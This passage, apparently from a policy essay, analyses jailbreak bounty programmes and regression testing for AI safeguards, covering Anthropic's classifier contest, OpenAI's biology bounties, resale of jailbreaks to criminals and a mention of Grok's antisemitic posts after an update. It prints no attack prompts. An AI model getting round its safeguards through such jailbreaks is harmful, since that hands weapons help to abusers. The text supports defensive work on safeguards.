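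Two features made the contest easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough to count, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that everyone faced the same target. In normal use, it could have watched for accounts that kept triggering the classifiers and updated its defences. The contest therefore measured how long participants took to find a failure, but not how long Anthropic would take to fix it.

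Anthropic raised its top reward from $15,000 to $25,000 in a May 2025 bounty. If jailbreakers respond to money as weakly as the bounty hunters Sridhar and Ng studied, the increase would bring only 5% to 11% more findings. Anthropic's open programme for Fable 5 pays nothing.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

In July 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get ChatGPT Agent to answer ten questions on biology and chemistry. It has run similar contests for later models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that participants in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes on weapons can't see the criteria the companies use to grade their work.

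OpenAI does not appear to have published how many jailbreaks these bounties uncovered, how long they took to find or how quickly it repaired them. Participants can't supply this information because they sign a secrecy agreement. A large payout would show that the bounty had found a failure in the safeguards. If there is no payout, outsiders can't tell without these figures whether the safeguards were strong, too few people took part or the grading was strict.

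### Fame and other buyers

Some finders may want recognition more than money. Maillart and colleagues note that finding a rare flaw can make a researcher's career. When finders turn down a secrecy agreement to keep that credit, a falls, and if they publish the flaw instead, b rises.

Developers can easily give public credit to people who find failures. On 18 February 2025, Anthropic named the winners of that month's contest and described in general terms what had worked. This was safer than it would be for a live product because the contest ran on a separate demonstration that had already closed. For a live model, the developer could name the finder once the fix was in place.

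Criminal buyers are harder to outbid. Herr and colleagues write that malicious buyers will almost always pay more for a software flaw than its maker will, sometimes far more. Jailbreaks of hosted models probably sell for less, because the developer can block them for every buyer at once. But a seller can sell the same jailbreak several times and then claim the bounty. Anthropic has warned, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, that a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell if no legitimate channel pays well.

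Maillart and colleagues recommend that bounties compete on convenience instead of price. They compare bounties with Apple's music shop, which won customers from illegal downloading by being cheap enough and easy to use. For a bounty, that means quick decisions and predictable payment. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that developers publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals, which would help finders judge in advance whether they will be paid for a report.

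A bounty won't persuade people who want harmful answers for themselves to report the gaps they find. It can only help someone else find the same gaps first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and planning attacks.

### Too many reports

A bounty can also attract so many bad reports that staff take longer to reach the good ones. The small team behind curl, a free program that huge numbers of devices use to transfer data, ended its bounty in January 2026. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, blamed the huge number of worthless reports, many of them written with AI, and hoped that people would have no reason to send them without the money.

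In the race formula, the time a report waits in a queue adds to d. In the earlier example, a bounty with a half-day fix had a 37% chance of preventing abuse. If staff need two extra days to reach the valid report, the chance falls to 11%, below the 19% with no bounty and no queue. At these rates, a delay of about 28 hours cancels the whole benefit of tripling a.

Jailbreak reports are easier to check by machine than most reports of software flaws. A programmer has to read a written argument that some code is unsafe, but a developer can run a submitted prompt many times and grade the answers automatically. Anthropic's grader handled the February 2025 contest this way. It wrongly refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and Anthropic calculated that rerunning it with corrections would have changed 0.26% of all outcomes. That is accurate enough for sorting a queue of reports if a person reviews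 anything the grader passes. The method works less well for reports outside the prepared questions, because the grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards.

A fee or a limit on submissions would also reduce the flood of reports, but it would deter people who come across a single failure and have no record of earlier findings. Such people may supply a large share of a bounty's findings, since most recipients in the browser programmes had earned only one reward.

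### A regression between two windows

Fixed-length contests work well for the release of a new model but badly for regressions, because an update can weaken a safeguard at any time. If a bounty is open for two months a year and regressions occur at random, about 17% will occur while it is open. For the rest, the next window will be an average of five months away, and many will have been fixed by accident before it opens. If the contest lasted one week a year, only 2% would occur while it was open.

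Contests may also test a system that differs from the deployed product. If the developer freezes the system for a contest, participants can't find regressions from later updates, and a separate demonstration doesn't have the product's faults. A contest on the classifier alone would have missed the configuration faults that the UK AI Security Institute found in OpenAI's products.

A year-round programme is open whenever a regression appears, but by then most finders may have found the easy flaws and left. Maillart and colleagues advise companies to direct finders to major updates, when new flaws are most likely, and to raise rewards temporarily. For a safeguard, a public announcement would also alert abusers. A developer could avoid this by notifying only its accepted participants, but fewer people would then be searching.

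The alternative is to test automatically after every change. The developer keeps a library of past jailbreaks and forbidden requests and runs them against each new version before release, then again through the public interface that customers use. The second run matters because some faults lie outside the model. For example, the update behind Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 changed code around the model, so testing the model alone would have found nothing.

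Random variation makes the results harder to interpret. Suppose the library holds 1,000 old jailbreaks, the developer runs each one ten times, and each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success even when nothing has changed. The 10,000 runs will produce about ten successes by chance, so a single success is weak evidence that a jailbreak works again. If the developer investigates only jailbreaks that succeed at least twice, it will have a false alarm about once in 22 rounds of testing. If the update has reopened a jailbreak that now works 30% of the time, the developer will still investigate it in 85% of rounds.

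Chrome's developers already combine the two approaches. Google's fuzzing system tests the browser automatically, and members of Google's security team told Herr and colleagues that its purpose is to find flaws before malicious actors do. The system keeps finding the same flaws, which made the rediscovery count unreliable but also allows it to detect when an old flaw returns. Sangfor scores each new classifier on earlier threats, which is the nearest published equivalent for AI safeguards.

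Automatic testing covers only the methods in the library. Suppose half of all regressions reopen a known jailbreak, and testing before release stops 85% of those. The regressions that testing doesn't stop enter the race, with the same rates as before and a fix that takes half a day.

| | Regressions that cause no abuse |
|---|---|
| Neither | 19% |
| Bounty only | 37% |
| Automatic testing only | 53% |
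| Both | 64% |

Whether testing or the bounty does better depends on the invented assumption that half of regressions reopen a known jailbreak. If only one in ten did, testing alone would prevent abuse in 25% of cases and the bounty would do better. A developer could find its own figure by checking how many past regressions its library of known jailbreaks would have caught. Each report it pays for also adds a new jailbreak to that library, to be tested on every later update.
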